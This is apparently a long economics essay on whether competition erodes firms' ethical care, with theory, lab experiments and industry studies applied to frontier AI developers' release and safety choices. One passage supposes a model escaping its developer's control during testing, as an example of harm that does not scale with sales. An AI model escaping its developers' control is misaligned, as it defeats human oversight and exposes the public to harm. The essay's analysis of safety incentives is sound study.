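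Dewatripont and Tirole's result applies poorly to delaying a release, even when customers pay for the product. A developer that postpones a new model can discount its older one, but the discount doesn't give customers the capabilities that only the new model has. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, which suggests that many customers want the latest one. The result is therefore more reassuring about safeguards inside a product than about delaying its release.

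### Costs and harms that do not grow with sales

Another condition is that extra care costs the same amount for each additional customer. Monitoring roughly meets this condition, because a developer that serves twice as many requests has about twice as many to check. Testing before release does not, because its cost is spread across all customers. A $100 million testing programme costs $2 per customer for a developer with 50 million customers and $10 for one with 10 million. A developer therefore has less reason to pay for such tests if more developers divide the same market, and more reason if competition helps it grow.

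A developer also spends a great deal training a frontier model before it has any customers. That alone doesn't invalidate the result, because Dewatripont and Tirole allow for costs that don't depend on the firm's level of care.

They also assume that suppliers are consequentialists, whose concern grows in proportion to the harm their sales cause, so two tonnes of carbon emissions bother them twice as much as one. A supplier acting from duty may instead get the same satisfaction from behaving well however much her firm sells. But the profit she gives up by behaving well grows with sales, so she takes less care as the firm grows. New rivals that shrink her share of a fixed market therefore make her more careful, while competition that increases her sales makes her less careful. A Kantian supplier takes full care under any amount of competition.

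The kind of misconduct may also matter. In a model by the economist John Thanassoulis, markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. AI developers may not respond with much emotion to unidentified strangers.

The worst harms from AI may not grow with sales either. If thieves steal a model's weights, or the model escapes its developer's control during testing, the damage doesn't depend on how many people subscribe. Preventing such harms may also cost about the same for a large developer as for a small one. Suppose that better security costs $100 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm to others. If we ignore any private return, a developer with an a of at least 0.2 would find the security worth buying, whatever its sales. Competition again doesn't affect the decision, though for a different reason than in Dewatripont and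 Tirole's model.

The replacement argument applies again, however, if rivals are careless. When thieves can steal a similar model from another developer, the security upgrade prevents much less than $500 million of harm, and offering customers a discount doesn't change that. Dewatripont and Tirole's answer to the argument works only where the harm depends on which developer serves the customer.

### When the careful firm cannot cover its costs

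Suppose competition pushes the price of the chatbot down to $10.05 a month. To add the precaution and keep its customers, the firm would have to charge $9.95, five cents less than the chatbot costs to run. Its managers may accept this loss, but the firm will run out of money unless somebody covers it.

Dewatripont and Tirole model competition among suppliers that differ in their concern for others, and they also consider non-profits, which must still cover their costs. More ethical suppliers take more care at first. But if customers prefer the less ethical product, competition eventually drives every supplier towards the conduct of the least ethical one, which Dewatripont and Tirole call a race to the ethical bottom. If only non-profits serve a market and competition is intense, the entry of one profit-seeking firm can lower every non-profit's level of care from what is best for society to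 what the new firm chooses.

A non-profit may lower its safety standards to match the newcomer's without becoming less altruistic. Under intense competition, it loses nearly all its customers if its product is even slightly less attractive, and it has no profit left to compensate them with. A widely used product that is a little safer than its rivals' prevents more harm than a very safe one that nobody uses. Copying most of the newcomer's conduct can therefore be the non-profit's most altruistic choice, although the same reasoning can also serve as a convenient excuse.

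Dewatripont and Tirole find that concern for others can still affect a firm's conduct after competition has removed the influence of its managers' own ethics, if employees or investors pay for it. Employees may accept lower wages to work for a more ethical firm, and investors may accept lower returns. Both reduce the firm's costs, so it can afford more care at the same price.

Ponthière and Stevens think that the need to cover costs limits the original result much more than Dewatripont and Tirole admit. They show that this need can make an ethical firm take less care even when its customers want ethical conduct. In their numerical example, one firm cares about others and its rival cares only about profit, while customers will pay both for some care. When competition is weak, the ethical firm chooses a care level of 1.75 and the selfish firm chooses 1. Competition reduces only the care beyond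 what customers pay for, so as it increases, the ethical firm's level falls to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11. At 1.11, the firm acts as if it cared about others only about a ninth as much as it does.

Dewatripont and Tirole had already identified the problem, so the dispute is partly about how often it arises. Training costs make it more likely in AI. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on training and has 50 million customers needs $100 a year from each, or about $8.33 a month, to cover training alone. In the first row of the table, that would leave only $1.67 of the $10 profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit suggests that at least one developer has had some money to spare, though how much depends on which costs the adjustment leaves out.

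Outside capital can loosen or tighten the limit. Investors can keep a careful developer going while it loses money, and a few may do so because they share its concerns. Most expect profits later, which makes them sensitive to signs that a rival is pulling ahead. Shleifer describes similar pressure on young technology firms around 2000. Some, including Amazon, paid for their operations by selling new shares, so they needed a high share price, which encouraged aggressive accounting across the sector. An AI developer that will soon need more money likewise has to impress investors as well as customers, and it can't win investors over with lower prices.

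The economist William Baumol, whose work Ponthière and Stevens revive, concluded in 1991 that society should not rely on firms to bear costs for ethical reasons. He argued that firms under perfect competition cannot afford to, and that managers have no special right to choose society's goals. He thought that a responsible firm helps governments design good rules and doesn't lobby to weaken them.

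### What customers can see

Customers who want firms to take care can reward a careful firm only if they can tell which firms are careful and let that affect what they buy. Ponthière and Stevens doubt that people express all their moral concerns when they shop, because buyers share the guilt with everyone else in the market, see others buying the same thing, and concentrate on price. They cite a German study in which some people concerned about farm animal welfare were unwilling to pay more for it. If customers act on only half of their concern, firms take less care at every level of competition, but more competition does not reduce care further.

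When customers can't tell firms apart, the number of competitors matters directly. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) change one assumption in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, so that customers see only the average level of care in an industry. If one of n firms improves its conduct, the average rises by only 1/n of that improvement, and the firm's rivals share the reward.

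Suppose customers would pay $1 a month more for a precaution that costs 40 cents. A monopolist would take it even if its managers cared only about profit. With five equal firms, a firm that acts alone can raise its price by only 20 cents, so a selfish firm would not take the precaution. If each firm counted half of its rivals' profits as its own, perhaps because they held shares in one another, the return would rise to 60 cents, which again exceeds the cost. An agreement that covered only prices would not help.

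The effect reverses if customers prefer careless products, because a careless firm then shares the gain with its rivals. In both cases, Baland and Ferroni find that competition changes only the firm's private return and leaves its ethical motive intact.

Customers can see only some of the care an AI developer takes. A business notices when a chatbot gives its clients bad advice, but it can't easily check how well the developer protects its model weights or what it found in internal tests. Developers partly share a reputation for these less visible precautions, which is why Anthropic's prospectus describes rivals' accidents as a risk to its own business. Baland and Ferroni note that labels can help customers identify ethical producers. Credible outside inspections could do the same for AI developers, and would let a careful developer keep more of the reward for its precautions.

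## Does competition make people less moral in experiments?

The models in the last section show how competition affects people's choices, mostly with their concern for others held fixed. Competition might also weaken that concern. Economists have tested this in experiments, where they can set the payoffs, have a deal harm a real person who isn't part of it, and compare people who have rivals with people who have none.

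### The price of a mouse

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 to let a mouse die. The mice were unwanted laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers kept alive every mouse participants spared. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In a second version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In this version, 72.2% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

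The two versions also differed in the number of rounds. People who decided alone chose once, while buyers and sellers bargained for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted a seller as willing if she accepted €10 or less in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the bargaining and the number of rounds separately. Either two people bargained over how to split 20 Swiss francs, or one person decided which splits to accept for both. Taking the money cancelled a donation of 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

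| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The rate is 41.2% when one person decides once and 74.5% when two people bargain for ten rounds, which is close to Falk and Szech's result. But bargaining makes little difference when the number of rounds is the same. Playing ten rounds instead of one adds about 30 percentage points, with or without bargaining.

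Part of that increase comes from how willingness is counted, since a person who takes the money in even one of ten rounds counts as willing. If we use each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fall to about 57%, still well above 41%. About 40% of the people who decided alone for ten rounds never changed their price, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. In their most moral round, the others resembled people who chose once, but in their least moral round 89.5% of them accepted 10 francs or less. Bartling and colleagues suggest moral licensing as a possible reason, meaning that a person who has behaved well feels entitled to a lapse. An AI developer faces a similar temptation at every release, so a few careful releases are weak evidence about the next one.

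These results don't rule out an effect of competition. With about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. A market with one buyer and one seller also involves little competition, because neither has a rival and either can save the donation by refusing to deal.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, studied a market with five buyers and five sellers. Each could make one trade per round, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. A comparison group made choices alone for the same number of rounds. Over four rounds, 89% of traders gave up a donation for €1.50 or less at least once, compared with 59% of people deciding alone. In the first round the figures were 62% and 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. The market therefore had some effect beyond that of repetition.

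But markets did not always eliminate fair behavior. Ziegler and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao in which fair and unfair products both remained on the market. Swiss consumers made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often when deciding alone than in the market, but the difference was not significant in every analysis.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

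When two experiments disagree, it is hard to tell whether the cause is chance or some detail of the design. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with 45 simultaneous experiments. Ninety-five research teams each submitted a design for an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with a competitive version and a comparison version. The organisers drew 50 designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In total 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment. The teams fixed their analyses in advance and the organisers reported every result, so disappointing results could not be left out.

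The teams defined competition and morality very differently. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, and the researchers measured how much they exaggerated. In another, people positioned sliders on a screen, and the competitive version paid £10 to the best of 25 players. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, groups of four turned words into numbers, and the best players in the competitive version received symbolic medals. The players could then raise or lower one another's earnings at a small cost to themselves.

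On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022) using each team's own analysis, and −0.086 when Huber and colleagues analysed every experiment in the same way. The average person under competition behaved about as morally as someone at the 47th percentile of those without it.

The effect varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.185 in the first analysis and 0.169 in the second, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. In the teams' own analyses, eight of the 45 experiments found harm at the usual 5% significance level, two found a benefit, and 35 found no clear effect.

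Huber and colleagues tried to explain the differences by the kind of moral behaviour each team measured, whether winning earned money, and whether behaving badly helped a person win. Together these features explained at most 6.4% of the variation. One would expect people to behave worst when bad behaviour helps them win, but 45 experiments are too few to test that well.

The small average effect may be slightly overestimated, because dropout rates differed noticeably between the two versions in four experiments. Adjusting for this shrinks the average to about −0.065. There was no clear effect in the half of the designs that the teams rated highest.

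Only nine of the 45 experiments measured donations to charity, while 23 measured cheating or deception. Exaggerating a puzzle score to earn a few pence is quite different from exposing strangers to harm. In the three experiments described above, people also had full control over whether their own misconduct happened. If a player reported her score honestly, no rival could misreport it. An AI developer that holds back a model often lacks that control, because a rival may release a similar one.

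### When someone else would do it anyway

A person is pivotal if her own choice changes the outcome. People who make the replacement argument believe they aren't pivotal. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) reduced people's control over the outcome while offering them the same money. They divided 128 people into groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. Members chose at the same time whether to take €10, and if anyone took it, all eight mice died.

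In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of people who each decided about one mouse alone. All the mice in all 16 groups died. The 46.0% figure is 57 of 124 people, the same count as in Falk and Szech's 2013 study, so the two studies probably share a comparison group and are not fully independent evidence.

A short calculation explains why the money became more tempting. Let q be a person's estimate of the chance that all seven others will refuse, and let m be the value, in euros, that she places on the eight mice's lives. Refusing costs her €10 and saves the mice with probability q, so she refuses if

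q × m > 10

If she thinks her chance of being pivotal, q, is 50%, she refuses when the mice are worth more than €20 to her. If she thinks it is 5%, they must be worth more than €200. In the rule from the first section, a lower q reduces D, the harm that her restraint prevents, even if a, her concern for the mice, does not change.

Consistent with this account, participants took the money more often when they thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome. From these choices, Falk and colleagues estimated that participants valued the eight mice at about €71 on average. Even after counting the €10 payments, group members ended up about €65 worse off on average, by their own values, than if everyone had refused.

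Among people who were certain that their choice would make no difference, 17.9% still turned down the €10. Duty or warm glow can explain their refusal, but a concern for outcomes can't.

Falk and colleagues found the same pattern with a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves rather than have €15 go to the charity. In groups of eight, where a single selfish choice destroyed the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept the €10, and every group lost its donation. The researchers then announced a second round. Group members now knew that their donation was lost, and 70.8% of them kept the money. People who decided alone behaved almost exactly as before.

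Group members overestimated their own influence. Given how often people chose to donate, the chance that seven others would all do so was only 0.2%, and almost everyone guessed higher. If anything, more accurate beliefs would have made them behave worse. Eighty-seven outsiders who predicted the results made similar errors, which suggests that participants were not exaggerating their powerlessness to excuse themselves.

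In real industries, companies can often see what others have already done. Falk and colleagues therefore had the members of 30 further groups decide one at a time, with each person seeing the earlier choices. About 32% of people took the money while the donation was intact, compared with about 95% once somebody had destroyed it. Among those who went first, 43.3% took the money in the first round and 76.7% did in the second, by which time most of those who had held back had seen someone after them destroy the donation.

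### When a whole market can replace you

The groups of eight had no prices or bargaining, but Ziegler and colleagues tested the replacement argument in markets, varying how many trades each person could make. In the market described earlier, each person could trade once per round, so a seller who stayed out reduced the number of possible trades. In a larger version, each person could make three trades. In the last version, any trader could make all 15 trades in the market, so the others could make any trade that one person refused.

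The first trades earned a buyer and seller €3.80 between them and the last only 20 cents, while every trade cost the charity €1.50. The second column of the table gives the number of trades as a share of the number entirely selfish people would make. The third gives the share of traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades.

| Market | Trades made | Traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|
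| One trade each | 75.5% | 16% |
| Up to three trades each | 78.3% | 32% |
| No individual limit | 99% | 83% |

The first 40% of trades are hard to call immoral, since the traders gained more than the charity lost. The last trades are harder to defend. Only 9% of the people in the market with no limit would cancel a donation for 20 cents when they decided alone.

Among traders who cared more than average about the donations, 72% tried to make the 20-cent trades. This suggests that the result didn't come only from a few callous traders, although nothing stopped such traders from making all the trades. When Ziegler and colleagues formed markets only from people with middling concern, and told the participants this, the participants still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

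The researchers also changed what people believed about the other traders. Before one late trade, they showed some participants an earlier session in which many people had tried to trade at that point, and others a session in which nobody had. Among those who could make the first offer, 70% tried to trade after seeing the session with many attempts, compared with 44% after seeing the session with none. Because the researchers chose who saw which session, this is good evidence that expecting to be replaced makes people behave worse.

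The participants still cared about the donations, although Ziegler and colleagues call the result a complete erosion of morals. Those in this market rated cancelling a donation for money as socially inappropriate, about as much as people in the other markets did. When they later decided alone again, they required about 20 cents less than before to cancel a €1.50 donation. This suggests their concern had weakened somewhat, but it weakened about as much in the market with three trades each, where people behaved far better.

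Most of the difference between those two markets must therefore come from D. The traders correctly believed that somebody else would cancel the donation. A pure altruist with the same belief would have traded too. But the belief was true only because nearly everyone acted on it. If all ten traders had refused the last few trades, the charity would have kept the money.

Breaking up the least scrupulous company does little to restore restraint if others can take over its sales. Ziegler and colleagues suggest limiting how much each trader can trade, because then a trader who holds back reduces the total amount traded. A quota for the whole market could make things worse, because other traders can use whatever share a conscientious trader gives up.

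### Can a norm take the excuse away?

A clear moral standard might make it harder to use the replacement argument as an excuse. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that when there was no social norm against a selfish choice, participants were more inclined to make it if someone else could otherwise do so. When people generally regarded the choice as immoral, participants did not use this excuse.

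Ziegler and colleagues' traders, by contrast, gave in even though they disapproved of trading. Their disapproval was fairly mild, averaging around "somewhat socially inappropriate", and each trade cancelled only a small donation. They also repeatedly saw other people trade. Any of these could explain the different result, but we can't tell which from either experiment.

Norms may also weaken as people use the excuse. In a study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that replacement excuses changed people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and how far others accept it, and made selfish consumption seem less wrong to them. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, participants in markets with multiple trades also came to believe that others were more selfish than they really were, because they inferred what others cared about from how they behaved in the market.

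People can defend a norm by punishing those who break it. Ziegler and colleagues describe a large experiment with non-students, by Tobias Riehm and others, in which people often punished immoral trading when given the chance. Traders also preferred to make their decision depend on whether others entered the market, much like the conditional cooperators discussed earlier.

A norm against releasing a dangerous model is harder to apply than a norm against cancelling a vaccine donation, because AI developers can honestly disagree about which models are dangerous.

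### An AI race for money

None of these experiments was about AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to play companies racing to develop a technology. Their analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

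At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds therefore faced a 20% risk.

The following table shows a company's expected points over nine rounds, the average length of a race, if each company makes the same choice in every round.

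| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risks, both companies would do far better if both stayed safe. But if its rival always chooses Unsafe, a company is slightly better off doing the same, even at 90%, because it would certainly lose by playing Safe. A company may also be tempted to choose Unsafe just once, since a single unsafe round wins the race by half a step against a rival that stays safe for all nine rounds. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one round brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the company can expect 99 points on average.

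Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. They added the 10% version later.

The researchers also searched the data for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

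The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This difference was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

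The game doesn't measure altruism, since nobody outside it could be hurt and a setback destroyed only the player's own earnings, which made playing Safe a matter of prudence. A selfish player also had good reason to copy a rival's unsafe move, because finishing half a step behind meant losing the whole prize. In real races, conditional cooperation could produce the same copying, but this experiment can't distinguish it from self-interest.

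The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. A player who finished behind never faced the setback, however often it had chosen Unsafe, so it had little to lose by trying to catch up. A real developer that trails its rivals can still cause an accident, and strangers may bear most of the loss.

The experiment does show that competition can make players less cautious even when they bear all of the risk themselves. A close race may therefore also override private reasons for safety, such as avoiding lawsuits.

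People also differed a great deal in how they played. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models and found that human strategies varied more than the models' did (*Humans Are More Diverse*). An average rate of unsafe play is therefore a poor guide to how any particular pair of companies will behave, since that may depend heavily on who runs them.

### From participants to companies

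Simply having a rival appears to change moral behaviour only slightly. Being replaceable and seeing others go ahead have larger effects, and repeated temptation affects behaviour even without a rival. How strongly these factors affect a company depends on its position in the industry and the kind of harm it might cause.

The groups of eight resemble a situation in which any single developer can create a danger. Suppose that several companies could each publish the weights of a model that helps people make a weapon. Once one has done so, the others can't undo it by holding back. If each company has the same 41.7% chance of holding back as the people in the charity experiment, a company with seven rivals has a 0.2% chance that all of them hold back, making its own decision pivotal. With three rivals, the chance is still only 7%, but it rises to 73% if each rival has a 90% chance of holding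 back.

Other harms grow with the number of customers, as in Ziegler and colleagues' markets. A developer can reduce such harm by limiting its own sales, unless its rivals can easily serve the same customers. A shortage of computing power might keep rivals from serving them for a while, much as the limit on individual trades did in the experiment.

Real companies are less replaceable than the participants were, because the timing of their decisions matters. In the experiments, the only outcome was whether the donation survived. If a leading developer holds back a model and a rival releases a similar one three months later, the delay has still prevented three months of harm and given others time to prepare. The argument that someone else would do it anyway is therefore weakest for the company with the longest lead, and strongest for one whose rivals have already released something just as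 dangerous.

As in the earlier experiments, the sums of money were small, which limits how far the percentages apply to AI companies. Most participants were also anonymous, while employees, journalists and regulators watch what an AI company decides. Being watched could make a company more restrained, or it could add to the pressure to keep up with competitors.

Secrecy about unreleased models could also lead companies to misjudge their rivals. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, showing people a busier market made them trade more, although their own had not changed. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to release a dangerous model may likewise drop its own precautions.

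## Do firms in other industries cut quality or safety when competition rises?

Most people in the experiments above risked a few dollars, while garages, rating agencies and laboratories risk their income. Some of these firms have left records detailed enough to show what they did when competition increased. The records seldom show why, and a firm can have several reasons for behaving responsibly.

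### Three explanations of corporate responsibility

Bénabou and Tirole (2009), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, give three explanations of why a company might do more for others than the law requires. One is that doing so can raise long-run profit. A firm that saves money on safety or pollution control earns more this year but may face lawsuits, boycotts and clean-up bills later, so a patient owner would spend the money. A good image may also persuade regulators to leave the firm alone.

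Another explanation is that the company acts for its customers, employees or investors, who are willing to give up some money for a good cause. A coffee drinker can't easily send money to the people who grew the beans, but a café chain can buy fair-trade coffee and charge a little more for it, and its managers are still maximising profit when they do.

Managers or directors may also pursue their own philanthropy at shareholders' expense. Milton Friedman objected that they should give away their own money instead. If investors want only the highest return, managers can spend shareholders' money this way on a large scale only when they are hard to fire.

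Only this last explanation gives the people who run the company a motive to help others, and even then they may mainly want prestige. Bénabou and Tirole mention Dennis Kozlowski. Under him, the manufacturer Tyco gave $35 million to charities he chose, and he sat on the board of a museum whose travelling shows Tyco supported. When a company acts on behalf of its customers or staff, they are the ones who care about strangers, and the company earns money by serving them. In the rule from the first section, the first two explanations raise b, the private return, while the third works through a or w, the managers' own concern and satisfaction.

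It is hard to tell from profits which explanation is right. Bénabou and Tirole report that responsible firms earn about the same returns as others, or slightly more. Profits should be higher under the first two explanations and lower under the third, so a mixture of firms could produce almost any result. Profitable firms may also find good works easier to afford. If responsibility pays by preventing rare disasters, researchers would need a very large sample to detect the benefit, and a manager with only one company's accounts is even less likely to see it.

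### Garages that pass dirty cars

Drivers usually want their cars to pass emissions tests, however much the cars pollute. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 private garages, dealers and other test sites in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price. Garages earn much more from repairs than from tests, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

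On average, 93% of cars passed. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional competitor, about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

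Garages in crowded areas might differ in other ways, so the researchers checked whether fear of losing customers explained the result. Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at 442 sites that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Each competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 points, but had almost no effect for cars from 2001 or later, whose tests were harder to fake. Competition also had no significant effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

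New garages responded most to competition: each nearby competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at garages in their first year, compared with 0.07 at established garages. About 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year, and they could not attract drivers with a discount because the price was fixed.

These garages fit the case in Dewatripont and Tirole's model where prices are fixed and customers prefer a less ethical product. The law reduced the problem but did not end it. New York audited every test site at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

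### Credit ratings that take years to prove wrong

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Borrowers pay for the grades and want high ones, while investors can use them for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded, faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

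*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), firms' ratings averaged 0.19 steps higher, as if about one firm in five had moved up a single step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and was only marginally significant.

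Ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. In one analysis, firms with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as firms with good ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An agency gives up fees now to be accurate because it expects to earn money later from its good reputation, and rivals reduce those later earnings. The punishment for bad ratings is also slow, because defaults are rare and many bonds have ten or twenty years to run.

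Other economists dispute the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence on the ratings of governments is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The evidence that competition lowers standards is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for emissions tests.

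Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, which makes analysts a useful comparison. Analysts earn their income indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong.

### Scientists who race to publish

Firms and researchers also compete to be first, as AI developers do. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this competition among biologists who determine the 3D shapes of proteins. A public database scores each finished structure on objective measures, such as how finely the data resolve its details. This lets economists measure how carefully scientists did the work separately from how important it was.

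A scientist who keeps working on a protein structure improves it but risks publishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost such races received 21% fewer citations. Important proteins should attract more rivals, so the theory predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of this forecast were over 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner (a typical project takes 1.8 years), and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same scientist also did worse work on her more promising projects, by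 about half a standard deviation, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins can't be the whole explanation.

Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins had lower-quality structures because they were harder to work on. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity barely changed the result. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race. The US government funds these groups to work out a wide variety of structures, which helps other researchers, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality, it should have fallen just as much for these groups. Their structures were also worse for promising proteins, but the drop was smaller.

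The comparison shows what happens when being first matters less, but it doesn't show that the structural-genomics scientists cared more about other people, since their jobs had different incentives. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, in which scientists led to expect more competition planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

The possibility of a rival seems to have mattered more than actual rivals. Teams raced each other on only about 10% of even the most promising structures, but they work in secret and so can't tell whether anyone else is close.

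Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### When competition makes firms more responsible

Competition had the opposite effect in American manufacturing. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied 34 large cuts in US import tariffs from 1992 onwards. The cuts halved tariffs on average and exposed American firms to more foreign competition. She matched 254 affected firms with 254 similar firms in industries without a large cut, and compared how the two groups changed over the next three years.

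Her measure counts a firm's strengths in areas such as product quality, employee relations and the environment, as judged by an independent ratings company. The affected firms gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the others, an increase of 18% to 23% from an average of 1.75. The two groups' counts had changed almost identically for five years before the tariff cuts, so the cuts probably caused the difference.

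Flammer argues that American firms couldn't match foreign prices, so they tried to win over local customers and workers. The effect was larger for firms that sell directly to consumers. The firms concentrated on customers and employees, whose goodwill they needed, rather than on the environment or society at large. General Electric's chief executive said his company's environmental programme "was never about corporate social responsibility" and had been a business decision from the start.

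The measure counts only firms' strengths, because Flammer considers it unsound to subtract their failings. A firm could therefore score higher by starting a childcare scheme even if its factories polluted as much as before.

Studies outside the United States also suggest that the effect of competition depends on the kind of responsibility. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* examines 48 countries from 2002 to 2015 and reports that stronger competition led firms to do more for workers, suppliers and customers. The effect was larger where social norms favoured such conduct. But *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* reports that Chinese firms facing more competition performed worse on the environment. Much of the harm from poor environmental performance falls on people who don't buy from the firms responsible.

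### What the people who pay can see and want

These results make more sense once we ask whether the people who reward the firm can see the costly quality and want it.

| Setting | Costly quality | What the firm or scientist is rewarded for | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturers (Flammer) | Good treatment of customers and staff | The same thing, which customers and staff can see | More of it |
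| Emissions tests (Bennett and colleagues) | Failing dirty cars | Passing them | Less of it |
| Credit ratings (Becker and Milbourn) | Accurate ratings | High ratings now, accuracy only years later | Less of it, though Bae and colleagues found no change in rating levels |
| Protein structures (Hill and Stein) | Careful work | Being first | Less of it |

The protein studies show that scientists rush even though the database scores every structure and anyone can look up the result, because they gain more from being first than from a good score. Publishing a firm's safety record will likewise have little effect if its customers care more about something else.

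None of these studies measured how much anyone cared about strangers. A garage owner who passes a car that should fail its emissions test may regret the pollution but still feel unable to risk losing the customer. The results show how owners' behavior changes when competition alters what they gain from being careful. On average, their concern for others was too weak to offset that change in behavior.

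### Non-profits among rivals

Non-profits have no shareholders to pay, so concern for others might influence them more. The theory discussed earlier predicts that they may still copy profit-seeking rivals when competition is intense. Mark Duggan found some evidence of this in a 2002 study of Californian hospitals. In 1990 the state began paying hospitals extra if they treated many poor patients, which made some of those patients profitable. Non-profit hospitals in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded more strongly to the new payments than non-profits in areas with few. Differences in the hospitals' finances did not explain this.

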